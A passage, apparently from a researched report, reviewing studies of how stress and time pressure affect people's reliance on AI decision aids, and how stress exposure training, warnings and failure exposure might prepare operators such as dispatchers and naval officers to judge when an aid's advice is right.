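| McGuire and Bernkopf | Trier test, no deadline | 90% or 60% | After their own answer | No overall change |
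| Johnson | Larger possible loss, graver disease | 70% | During a second round | More errors where the aid was wrong |

One likely reason the findings conflict is that the time pressure differed in strength. In older experiments, Rice and colleagues found that time pressure increased reliance on automation. Rieger and colleagues note that those experiments used much stronger pressure, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. With five seconds per bag, people have time to do some of the searching themselves.

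How good the aid is compared with its user also matters. The luggage screeners were slightly better than their aid, while the people who matched faces were far worse than theirs. A sensible person would respond to that difference, so the same deadline could increase reliance in one experiment but not in the other.

Difficult tasks have a similar effect because they make people unsure of their own answers. Participants in the face-matching experiment changed their answer to match a correct verdict on 30% of pairs when they had only guessed, and on 6.7% when they had felt certain. For wrong verdicts the figures were almost the same, 33% and 6.7%. Doubt made participants more likely to follow advice but didn't help them tell whether it was right.

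The effect of a deadline depends on whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgement. Someone who sees it first can save time by adopting it, but someone who has already answered needs time to reconsider. Cao and colleagues, whose work Swaroop and colleagues summarise, separately varied the time people had before their first answer and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the advice. Shortening the first period didn't consistently increase reliance, while shortening the second usually reduced it. A paramedic who has already tagged a casualty, and has three seconds to respond when her tablet recommends a different tag, may well keep her own even if the tablet is right.

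Stress may impair judgement differently than a deadline does, as the drift-diffusion model illustrates, so an experiment with a timer can't replace one with frightened people.

People also differ in how much they follow AI advice, and these differences last at least for a session. In the alien experiment, people who followed a lot of faulty advice in the first ten minutes tended to do the same in the next ten, with or without timers. Those who followed less of it in the first half went on to do better under time pressure than the assistant alone. Personality questionnaires were poor at predicting which group a person would fall into. In the puzzle experiments, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow the assistant, and the time limit didn't noticeably change that.

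### When following more is reasonable

Suppose an operator is right 90% of the time when calm and 70% of the time under pressure, while an aid is right 85% of the time in either case. Following every recommendation would lower the operator's accuracy by 5 percentage points in calm conditions but raise it by 15 under pressure. Relying more on the aid under pressure would therefore be a good decision, though an observer who saw only the increased reliance might call it automation bias.

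Now suppose that 5% of cases are unusual, and that in these cases the aid is right only 20% of the time, while an operator under pressure is right 60% of the time. The results for 1,000 decisions under pressure would be as follows.

| What the operator does | Correct in 950 ordinary cases | Correct in 50 unusual cases | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides everything alone | 670 | 30 | 700 |
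| Always follows the aid | 840 | 10 | 850 |
| Follows the aid but decides unusual cases alone | 840 | 30 | 870 |

Spotting the unusual cases raises accuracy only from 85% to 87%, but those 20 extra correct decisions may matter most if an unusual case is an airliner that the software has marked as hostile. Always following the aid causes 110 errors in ordinary cases and 40 in unusual ones, while deciding everything alone causes 280 and 20. If an error in an unusual case does more than 8.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error, even this badly impaired operator would do less harm by ignoring the aid than by always following it.

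Using the aid selectively is still the best policy, but the operator has to recognise unusual cases, and mistakes in doing so can cancel the benefit. In an ordinary case, the aid is right about 88% of the time and the operator about 71%. An operator who spots all 50 unusual cases but also mistakes about 112 of the 950 ordinary ones for unusual loses the whole gain in accuracy. If the operator spots only half of the unusual cases, about 56 such mistakes cancel the gain. For training, it is more useful to know how well people under stress can tell unusual cases from ordinary ones than how often they follow advice.

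In the alien experiment, following the AI's recommendations had benefits as well as drawbacks. Without an assistant, timers lowered people's average score from 66% to 51%. When the recommendation appeared alongside the puzzle, timers lowered the score only from 77% to 74%, even though people accepted many more faulty recommendations.

### Stress that these experiments left out

The experiments used short viewing times, deadlines, modest sums of money, a frightening description of an invented disease, and a stressful social test that ended before the decisions began. No participant was in danger or believed that a stranger's life depended on the answer. None of the experiments combined a confirmed stress response with a deadline, although emergencies usually involve both.

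The studies also provide little evidence about experts at work. The naval officers were guessing numbers, and the people who screened luggage had never worked as screeners. Experienced operators might resist bad advice better because the task takes them less effort, or they might check less because they have learned from years of accurate advice that checking is a waste of time. All the participants also decided alone, so the results don't show what happens when a stressed captain hears the aid's advice from a subordinate who already believes it.

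The claim that combat or a mass-casualty scene makes people defer to AI could be right, but it is therefore an extrapolation, mostly from volunteers who solved puzzles under time pressure. Testing it would require trained crews, tasks from their own work, a record of what each person would have decided alone, and many more than two wrong recommendations per condition. If the aid were as accurate as the one in the face-matching experiment, a crew would have to work through about 260 cases to encounter 20 errors.

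## Training people to decide under stress

One medic whom Hou and colleagues interviewed said that people in a crisis fall to the level of their training. But most training takes place in calm conditions, because people learn new skills more easily without distractions. Stress exposure training is meant to address this mismatch. Instructors explain stress to the trainees, teach them ways to cope with it, and then have them practise their task while the stress rises step by step.

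### How it differs from hard drill and resilience courses

Practicing in calm conditions may prepare people poorly for an emergency. Driskell and Johnston, in *Stress Exposure Training*, cite an experiment by Zakay and Wooler (1984) in which ordinary training improved people's decisions in ordinary conditions but not under time pressure.

A realistic drill with noise, smoke and deadlines can put trainees under stress without telling them what to expect or teaching them how to handle it. Some hard exercises serve mainly to find out who copes. In July 2026 Air Force Times asked veterans how the US military should prepare leaders for wars in which AI speeds up decisions. John Spencer, a retired Army officer, answered that anyone who wants to test character and judgement has "to put people under stress". He may well be right about testing, but a test doesn't teach the people who struggle how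 to cope.

A general resilience course may teach relaxation or a more hopeful outlook, but its weakness is that it isn't designed for any particular job. Stress exposure training has to be job-specific, because a ship's crew and an ambulance crew face different stressors and need different skills.

The method comes from psychotherapy. In the early 1970s Donald Meichenbaum and a colleague developed stress inoculation training to treat phobias, and therapists later used it for pain and anger. A skilled therapist usually worked with one client at a time to relieve their distress. Driskell and Johnston kept the three stages but changed the goal to doing a job well under stress.

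### The three phases, for an emergency dispatcher

Suppose a new dispatcher has finished her basic course. She can take an emergency call, decide how urgent it is and send an ambulance by radio, as long as the calls come one at a time. Her instructors now want to prepare her for a night when a storm causes dozens of calls at once.

In the first phase, they tell her that her heart will pound and her hands may shake, that callers will scream over her questions while others wait, and that she will be tempted to stay with the loudest caller. They also tell her how to respond, such as by looking at the whole queue after every call. Driskell and Johnston explain that people who don't expect a racing heart pay attention to it and may take it for a sign of catastrophe, which leaves less attention for the task. Inzana and colleagues (1996) tested this phase by itself. People who received such information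 before a computer-based decision task under high stress felt less anxious and made fewer errors than people who received only general instructions.

The second phase teaches skills. The dispatcher practises noticing a thought like "I'm going to lose this patient" and going back to the next question. She also practises typing, listening and using the radio at the same time, because practising tasks separately doesn't seem to help people combine them. In experiments from 1976 and 1980, people learned to read while taking dictation only after more than 50 hours of doing both together. She also has to learn to set priorities. In 1972, the crew of an airliner approaching Miami became so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they flew into the Everglades.

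Instructors can also have the dispatcher overlearn parts of the job, which means drilling them well past the point where she first gets them right. Soldiers who overlearned how to take apart and reassemble a machine gun made 65% fewer errors eight weeks later than soldiers who had trained normally. But people may keep giving an overlearned response when it has become wrong. It would make sense for the dispatcher to overlearn her opening questions ("Where are you? Is he breathing?") but not the choice of which patient gets the last ambulance.

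The third phase is graded exposure. The trainee might start with two calls from calm people, move on to four calls with a frightened caller and a time limit, and end with a dozen calls, heavy radio traffic and a supervisor who keeps asking for updates. She moves up a step once she has coped with the previous one, because Keinan (1988) found that stress training works only if trainees experience some success. Instructors should score whether she sent the right ambulance in time, since they can't judge that from how calm she looks.

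Many instructors regret that trainees know nobody will die in an exercise. Driskell and Johnston think that moderately realistic stress is enough and that extreme time pressure can leave trainees no chance of doing the task properly.

### The US Navy's programme after the Vincennes

After the Vincennes disaster, the Office of Naval Research funded a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), which ran through the 1990s. According to *Three Simulation Models of Naval Air Defense*, the TADMUS researchers found that officers forgot or mixed up the numbers, positions and movements of the contacts they were tracking, and held on to their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later.

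Some of this was due to the equipment. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that the existing displays served even experienced officers poorly in baseline tests. They built a new display for the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the fight on the captain's behalf. It listed the most urgent contacts, summarised the one an officer had selected, and showed how that contact's history fitted a friendly, neutral or threatening classification.

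The programme also developed critical-thinking training for decisions with little time, which Cohen, Freeman and Thompson (1998) describe in *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making*. This kind of training teaches officers to look for the assumptions behind their assessment and to deal with evidence that contradicts it. For example, a crew that has decided an aircraft is hostile would have to ask what it is assuming.

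This takes time, and another experiment supports a quicker approach. Johnston, Driskell and Salas (1997) taught some people to search the options systematically and others to scan the information quickly, consider few alternatives and decide early. The second group did better on a task that resembled real work. Driskell and Johnston conclude that a fast, untidy search can suit decisions made under time pressure with ambiguous data, though they don't claim it is better in general. An officer trained in both approaches would still have to judge whether there is time to question the first impression.

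In team self-correction, a crew reviews its own performance after an exercise. Johnston, Paris and Smith describe the procedure in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. The crew looks for good and bad examples of how its members exchanged information, communicated, supported each other and took the lead. An instructor runs the first review, and the officer playing the captain runs the next. The new display lets the crew replay the exercise and pause at difficult moments. For example, the rules told crews to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, but in the Persian Gulf a hostile aircraft could often fire before then. The crew could pause the replay there and agree on what to do next time.

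All the TADMUS training together would have taken about twelve and a half hours, which was too long for the programme's final experiment. The researchers counted 35 learning objectives for decision making, 31 for teamwork and 11 for managing stress, and they concentrated the experiment on the first two groups.

### What the final Navy trial found

*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision* (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002) reports on this trial with 96 naval officers, who had an average of 9.6 years' service. They worked in 16 teams of six on simulated air-defence consoles. Eight teams received the training and the new display, and the other eight had the usual preparation and equipment. Every team went through four half-hour scenarios. The researchers couldn't assign teams to the two conditions at random, but they tried to keep the mix of specialties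 similar.

A rater judged each team's teamwork from transcripts and videotapes without knowing which teams had trained. The trained teams were clearly better at exchanging information and communicating, and they showed more leadership. Their members may also have supported each other more, but that difference fell short of statistical significance.

The results for decisions are harder to interpret, because the paper combines performance with how hard people felt they were working:

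efficiency = (performance − workload) / √2

Both quantities are measured in standard deviations above or below the average. A team with average performance whose members feel half a standard deviation less burdened than average scores 0.35, so a team can score higher without making better decisions.

The captains and tactical action officers averaged 0.20 with the training and display and −0.32 without them. The other four members of each trained team, who didn't have the display, averaged −0.05, slightly below the 0.08 of their counterparts in the control group. This suggests that the display accounted for much of the difference among the captains and officers. Johnston and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, although the trial can't separate the two effects because it introduced the training and display together.

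The two groups' efficiency scores were almost the same for correct actions taken on time (0.01 and −0.05). For actions that were correct but late, the scores were 0.14 and −0.18, a difference that was significant only on a test for an effect in one direction. The researchers think that the trained teams deliberated longer and did better as a result. In air defence, however, a late warning may reach a pilot after the ship has fired. According to the paper, a separate analysis of the same experiment found better decisions.

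The reported results for these teams include no saliva measurements or anxiety scores. The workload questionnaire covered mental and physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, so it is uncertain how stressed the officers were.

### Feeling calmer and performing better

The most detailed comparison of the method's effects on anxiety and performance is a meta-analysis of its older, clinical version. In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They separately analyzed performance, general anxiety at the time, and anxiety about a specific task, such as a speech or a test.

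| Outcome | Correlation with training, all studies | Approximate effect in standard deviations | Correlation when trainees imagined the situation | Correlation when trainees acted it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less anxiety about the task | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Less general anxiety | 0.37 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Better performance | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

The third column converts each correlation r with the formula 2r / √(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size. An effect of 0.6 standard deviations would put the average trained person at about the 73rd percentile of untrained people. This gain is substantial but only half the size of the effect on anxiety about the task.

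It also rests on much less evidence. Only 11 of the meta-analysis's 70 comparisons measured performance, and just one took place outside a laboratory. The laboratory comparisons alone give a correlation of 0.24, equivalent to a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations. In nine of the 11, the control group had no contact with the researchers during the training period, so some of the benefit could come from the attention the trainees received.

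The last two columns, which matter most for designing a course, show that imagining a stressful situation reduced anxiety about the task more than acting it out did, but acting it out improved performance more. An instructor who judged exercises by how confident trainees felt afterwards might therefore pick one that improves performance less. The studies also differed in other ways, so the type of practice may not explain the whole difference. Extra sessions were also associated with lower anxiety but not with better performance.

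Performance also improved less in larger groups. Saunders and colleagues fitted a line to this trend, and it predicts no benefit in a group of 15. With eleven comparisons, the exact number is unreliable, but the trend is a reason to be cautious about teaching the method to a full lecture hall.

A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains* by Low, Sandercock and colleagues, is closer to high-risk work. It covers people who practised physical or technical skills under simulated pressure, in sport and in fields like law enforcement. After one outlier was removed, the average benefit was 0.67 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 1.12). Both beginners and experienced people benefited. The researchers advise coaches to add pressure to practice instead of relying on more practice, and they call for tests of how long the benefit lasts and whether it carries over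 to real life. Because the skills were physical or technical, the result is better evidence that pressure training improves a police officer's aim than that it improves her decision about whether to shoot.

One randomised trial did test its trainees outside the simulator. In *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, 30 people who had never flown learned to control an aircraft in a simulator. Half also learned to cope with stress, and practised during a cold pressor (very cold water on a hand or foot). All 30 then flew a real light aircraft on a stressful task, and the stress-trained group flew more smoothly. This is good evidence of transfer (training carrying over to new situations), though again for handling an aircraft and not for judgement.

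Some of the more relevant evidence on decisions comes from studies of teams. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1997) found that members of three-person teams under stress paid less attention to the team and more to their individual tasks. In a follow-up, they explained this effect to some teams, taught them skills such as giving each other feedback, and had them practise in a simulation. These teams kept a broader view of the shared task and performed better under stress than untrained teams.

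### Does it carry over to a stress nobody rehearsed?

Instructors can't predict every kind of stress a dispatcher will face. *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (Driskell, Johnston and Salas, 2001) tested whether people who had trained for one kind of stress would also cope with another. Participants did a laboratory task under stress, received stress training for those conditions, and did the task again. For the last trial, the researchers changed either the task or the source of stress, switching from noise to time pressure or from time pressure to noise. The training reduced the stress people reported and improved their performance, and both benefits remained after the change.

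If this holds generally, trainees learn more than to ignore one particular noise, perhaps how to return their attention to the task after any distraction. But people also tend to improve when they repeat a task, and comparing trainees with their own first attempt includes that improvement. Laboratory noise and time pressure are also much more like each other than like incoming fire or a dying child. The flight trial, in which people trained with cold water and then flew a real aircraft, is a harder test of the same idea, and its result also supports it.

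### When the stress should start

One objection to this kind of training, which Lazarus raised in 1966, is that stress interferes with learning the task itself. This applies especially to beginners, because stress hurts working memory most when there is a lot to remember, and beginners have to hold in mind what experts do without thinking. A dispatcher who is still looking for the right field on her screen would learn little from a simulated storm and might conclude that she isn't up to the job.

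Driskell and Johnston accept the point and recommend that trainees master the basics first. They cite Friedland and Keinan (1986), who found support for phased training that starts with simple conditions and becomes more realistic. Refresher courses should also let people practise the basic task before the stress begins.

The flight trial gives some reason to doubt this advice. Its participants were complete beginners who faced the cold pressor while they were still learning to fly, yet they ended up flying better than the control group. Moderate stress evidently doesn't always ruin early learning. However, the control group received no stress training, so the trial doesn't show whether the same training would have worked better a few lessons later. Waiting also has a risk, because in calm conditions people may learn habits that fail under pressure. Driskell and Johnston give the example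 of a learner driver who steers by lining up the left fender with the stripe in the middle of the road, a trick that is no use for more advanced driving.

It seems sensible to add stress once trainees can do the basic task without help, but before they have perfected a routine that they will have to abandon in an emergency. The right moment will differ from person to person, which is one reason engineers want simulators to find it automatically.

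### Simulators that respond to the body

An adaptive simulator changes its difficulty to suit the trainee. Many adjust based on performance, so they react only after the trainee has begun to make mistakes. *Enhancing Decision-Making Under Pressure* (Margondai, Willox and Mouloua, 2025) proposes a system that would respond earlier by reading bodily signals. It would track eye movements, small changes in how well the skin conducts electricity, and heart rate variability (the variation in the time between heartbeats, which tends to fall under stress).

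In their design, the system checks every 30 seconds which of five states the trainee is in, from "overwhelmed" to "optimal". If heart rate variability drops below 22 milliseconds or the skin response rises above a set level, the system cues the trainee to breathe more slowly and makes the scenario 15% to 35% easier. The scenarios include mass-casualty triage, a firefight and a cyberattack.

The paper reports a test of this kind of training on 171 computer simulations of soldiers. Those given the training scored an average of 87.3 out of 100, 15.2% higher than the 75.8 for conventional training, and became competent in 14.2 sessions instead of 18.9. But the researchers had programmed the simulated soldiers to lose points when their stress passed a threshold, and then gave some of them a trainer that lowered stress at about that threshold, so their higher scores are unsurprising. The large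 number of simulated results (20,520) makes the difference statistically significant without making it any more likely to occur in people.

Margondai and colleagues say that all their results come from simulation and present the work as a step before human trials. They have shown that the rules run as intended in a model, but the gains for real trainees and the forecast that the system would pay for itself within two or three training cycles are still untested.

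A trial with people would need to address two problems. The simulator could register exertion as stress, because a medic who has just dragged a casualty across a room has a fast pulse and sweaty skin whether or not she feels overwhelmed. The design also makes the task easier whenever stress gets too high, which may help people learn the basics but means a dispatcher will never practise under the level of stress she is training for. Graded exposure would require the system to raise the stress limit over the course, so that by the end she works through a level that would have triggered help in the first week.

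### Practice without a fluent, fallible adviser

Trainees in this tradition had to deal with noise, deadlines, ambiguous radar contacts and colleagues who failed to speak up. They seldom had an adviser that could give a wrong answer with a convincing reason. The Navy's new display was a kind of decision aid that ranked threats and organised the evidence about them, but Johnston and colleagues describe no scenario in which it misled the officers. Their measures also don't show whether officers who acted correctly had followed the display or overruled it.

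Some of the training might still help with AI advice. Officers who have learned to question the assumptions behind their own assessments could do the same with a recommendation, and a crew that shares information well may be quicker to notice when the advice contradicts what one of them sees on screen. Other lessons could backfire. A trainee who has practised pushing aside distracting thoughts may also push aside a justified doubt about the AI's advice, and one who has learned to consider few options and decide early may simply accept the option the system suggests.

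Overlearning is the clearest risk. If the AI aid suggests the right priority for every call in all three phases, the dispatcher will accept its suggestions hundreds of times as stress steadily rises, and never practise rejecting one.

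## Training people to judge when AI advice is right

A dispatcher whose AI aid was right on every practice call has never had to decide whether to believe it. Instructors can prepare her for that decision in four ways, which courses often mix together as "AI training".

| Training | What the dispatcher does | How it should improve her reliance |
|---|---|---|
| General AI knowledge | Takes lessons on how AI systems learn from data and where they tend to fail | She has realistic expectations of any AI system |
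| Warning about automation bias | Reads that people over-trust such aids and that this one makes mistakes | She has a reason to check |
| Practice with feedback | Handles recorded calls with this aid and learns after each one whether its advice was right | She knows how often, and on which calls, the aid is right |
| Failure exposure | Handles calls on which the aid fails without notice | She has seen that errors happen and what they look like |

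A good AI aid fails too rarely in ordinary practice for trainees to learn much from its failures, so instructors who use failure exposure make sure that some failures occur.

### General knowledge of AI

Someone who knows that an AI system learned from past examples should expect it to do worse on cases unlike those examples. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed a declaration asking militaries to teach their personnel what AI can and can't do. It is less clear whether such knowledge changes how people use AI advice.

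The largest study of this question is a survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had 7 or 10 seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation, labeled as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

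The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about what they had heard of AI and which applications they had used. They estimated that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after the algorithm's advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

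If a person's reliance on AI follows the same curve as they learn, a one-hour introduction could make complete beginners rely on it more, and only a longer course would reverse this. But the survey compared different people at a single time, and very few were experts: only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

A low switching rate isn't good in itself either, because the researchers decided at random whether each recommendation would be right, so about half were. It's more useful to look at how often switching corrected a mistake. Among people who had done poorly in practice and knew little about AI, only about half of the switches made on the algorithm's advice did. Among those with the most AI background, nearly 70% did. These people seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, though we can't tell from the survey whether a course would have the same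 effect.

### The West Point cadets

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to the 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public who had answered the earlier survey in 2022, were no older than 25 and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answer after 6.5% of recommendations and the young civilians after 11.6%. (The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23% and don't explain the difference.) The cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to the description as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was sensible of the cadets to use the description, but doing so couldn't make their answers more accurate, because the advice was right or wrong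 at random whichever description they read.

The researchers measured automation bias in the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the algorithm's advice. The civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and the cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could make this mistake. For rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimate rates of 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, background in AI, and attitudes to AI.

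Algorithm aversion, the paper's term for rejecting correct advice, was about as common among cadets (44.4%) as among civilians (45.1%). The researchers conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

This conclusion depends on a doubtful count. The paper says it includes only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but its totals are close to the estimated number of all easier rounds with algorithm advice. The 702 civilians had five easier rounds each and received an algorithm's advice in about 45% of all their rounds, which gives about 1,580, and the paper counts 1,592. The same calculation for the cadets gives 519, and the paper counts 516. Random advice should contradict people only about half the time, so both totals seem to include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with them. If so, someone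 who was right and kept their answer after the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected correct advice. The 45% rate of rejecting correct advice would then be far too high and could hide a real difference between cadets and civilians.

The lower rate of automation bias doesn't have this problem, but its cause is uncertain. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits training. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, more cautiously told Defense One that the study suggests such training "could be effective". He added that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

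Nobody assigned the cadets or the civilians to any training, so the study can't separate the effect of a West Point education from the effect of being the kind of person who gets into West Point. The course director invited 529 cadets to take the survey, and the 45% who completed it may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. Another problem is that chatbots became widespread in the three years between the surveys, though Kahn and colleagues argue that this made little difference to the average person's understanding of AI.

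The cadets were also much better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% right in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the civilians, which is barely better than chance. People who are guessing lose little by taking advice, even from an adviser they know nothing about, but someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape has a reason to reject it. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill, so differences in skill may still explain part of it.

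Their adjusted analysis also gives little support to the idea that AI lessons protected the cadets. On average, the cadets scored almost twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge. But after adjusting for whether people were cadets or civilians, those with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. One would expect some difference if the lessons were responsible. A proper test would randomly assign half of a new class to take the AI lessons before the aircraft task and the other half to take them afterwards.

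### Warning people that the aid makes mistakes

A warning is easy to give and can make people check more. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested warnings on 93 people, most of them psychology students, who acted as recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated everyone. The researchers built three errors into the ratings for each job. Two applicants had good ratings although they lacked an essential qualification, and one had a poor rating because the system had failed to recognise an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the pages behind the ratings.

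Before starting, one group read that similar systems had made errors and that checking was therefore essential. A second group read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and obliged them to check, and that they would have to explain their choices. A control group read only how the dashboard worked. The warned group checked more than the control group, but the group reminded of its responsibility did not. Since both texts told people to check, expecting errors seems to have increased checking more than feeling answerable for the result did. However, the warning also gave more detail about how the AI worked, which may have contributed.

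People who looked more closely at the pages that revealed the errors tended to choose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.49. This doesn't prove that the extra checking improved their choices, because careful people may both check more and choose better. The two benefits that Kupfer and colleagues report for the warning itself are that people checked more and had a higher opinion of their own decisions.

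They also describe an older flight-simulator experiment in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. This seems to contradict the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, in which Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) conclude that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias in novices or experts. Both can be right, because a warning may make errors less common without preventing them all.

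Parasuraman and Manzey found that people neglect to monitor automation when several tasks compete for their attention. The students had one task and plenty of time. A dispatcher with nine callers waiting may remember the warning but have no time to act on it.

### Two minutes of training in caution

A short warning can also help people judge the limits of their own knowledge. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners estimated the chance that statements about world affairs were true. They were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time.

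In an experiment within the study, 689 officials, chosen at random, first read that almost all earlier participants would have scored better if they had been less certain. Reading this took two minutes on average. Another 643 officials started without it. Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single statement is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the person gives and o is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A perfect score is 0, and anyone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.250. The officials who had read the information averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291. This is an improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation for two minutes' work, but the average trained official still did worse than someone who says "fifty-fifty" every time.

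Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to caution, which can improve scores even when people are no better at telling which statements are true. For example, if 57% of a set of statements are true, an official who gives each one a 90% chance of being true averages 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9² = 0.354. An official who gives each one a 75% chance averages 0.278, which is better because lower scores mean smaller errors.

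This study involved no AI advice, and the officials took only one survey, so it is unknown how long the effect lasts. The same lesson could do harm when applied to AI. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who doubted their own answer accepted the system's more often, whether it was right or wrong. A course that makes operators less sure of themselves but teaches them nothing about the aid could lead them to accept more of its errors. To avoid this, the course would have to make them equally cautious about the aid's answer and give them a way to find out which answer is better.

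### Letting trainees meet the aid's errors

People who know that an aid can fail may still not expect it to fail on the case in front of them. Failure exposure, in which trainees experience the aid failing, is meant to change this, and much of the early research on it comes from the Berlin Institute of Technology. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested what experiencing failures adds to a warning. They had 24 people run a simulated technical process that involved doing several tasks at once. An automated aid raised the alarm when something went wrong and then diagnosed the fault. In training, one group experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the other group was only told that the aid might fail.

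The people who had experienced missed alarms later monitored the alarms more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more than the other group did, and followed wrong diagnoses just as often.

The dispatcher could have the same problem. If her aid sometimes fails to flag a cardiac arrest in training, she will learn to listen for cardiac arrests that it hasn't flagged. But she may still believe it when it gives a heart attack the lowest priority, so her instructors need to include both kinds of error. The Berlin experiment had only 24 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect on wrong diagnoses, but it gives no reason to assume that experience with one kind of error protects against another.

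Kupfer and colleagues summarise other process-control studies in which people who met errors during training checked more afterwards and relied less on the system. But more checking doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error. Someone can look at the right reading and miss what it means, or notice the contradiction and explain it away, as the Vincennes crewman may have done with the airliner's civilian code. Trainees need to practise the whole sequence of finding the evidence, recognising that it conflicts with the advice, and deciding on something else.

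Replications of these experiments with current AI are hard to find. The recruiters' dashboard was presented as AI, but its users received only a written warning. Alami's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, comes closer. It examines decision aids that explain their recommendations, with healthcare and military operations in mind. Training reduced blind reliance on the AI, and explanations given by the system during the task could train people as well as a traditional guided course. High workload made people worse at using the explanations. The thesis doesn't repeat the Berlin comparison between experiencing errors and merely hearing about them.

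Results from the older simulators may not fully apply to current AI. A missed alarm is easy to recognise once the fault becomes obvious, whereas Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong priority. The errors can also change when the developer updates the model, so the dispatcher may look for mistakes the aid no longer makes and be unprepared for new ones. Instructors would then have to collect new examples and repeat part of the training after each major update.

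### Why experience on the job may not be enough

Practice with quick feedback can teach people how good an AI aid is. In the number-guessing game at the US Naval Postgraduate School, the researchers described two AI partners as equally accurate, but people came to rely more on the better one. They must have learned the difference during the game. In Shaw and Nave's study, people solving puzzles also rejected more wrong answers when they got feedback, but they were earning a reward too, so the feedback may not fully explain the improvement.

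Operators may not learn the same from using an aid at work, because they may rarely see an error there. If an aid is wrong on 2% of calls, a dispatcher has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of encountering no errors in 100 calls. She would need about 1,000 calls to encounter 20 errors, and she would have to notice them. If she follows a wrong recommendation to send no ambulance, she may never hear what happened to the patient.

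Even when people get feedback, it may come too late to show which decision was at fault. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Their 26 participants were video-game players who each commanded a naval force in six test games. One AI adviser recommended how many of the five aircraft to send to defend the player's own carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. The players had to make a decision once a minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds for each.

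The timing of the defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent their defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. Players who had lost a game therefore had good reason to overrule the defence adviser in the next one. Many instead kept their defence the same and sent their attackers later, which affected the score less.

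The players didn't learn from losing which advice to change. Parakh and Feigh conclude that they blamed the wrong adviser, but they inferred this from the players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players rated their trust in each adviser. A player might have held back the attackers as a reserve without blaming the attack adviser. The "best" defence was also only the one that went with the highest scores in these games, and the advisers' recommendations depended on what the player had already done. Players could see the score during the game, so the difficulty may have come as much from having many decisions mixed together as from the delay.

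Real emergencies mix decisions in the same way. If an ambulance arrives too late, the aid may have set the wrong priority, the caller may have given the wrong address, or the nearest crew may have been at another call. If the dispatcher hears only that the patient died, she may start to distrust an aid that was right, or keep trusting one that was wrong. A review after the shift would have to go through the decisions one at a time and show her what the aid recommended, what information was available to it, and whether its recommendation was correct. Recorded calls with known outcomes make this much easier, because the instructor can give the correct answer as soon as the trainee has decided.

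### When trainees learn to reject good advice

Showing people an aid's failures can also teach them to reject it when it is right. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) subtitled their paper on algorithm aversion "People erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". In another Berlin experiment, *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people had worked with a fault-finding aid before it failed, and whether this was the first or second failure they had met. Failures affected people more strongly than good experiences did, so one dramatic mistake in training might outweigh many correct recommendations.

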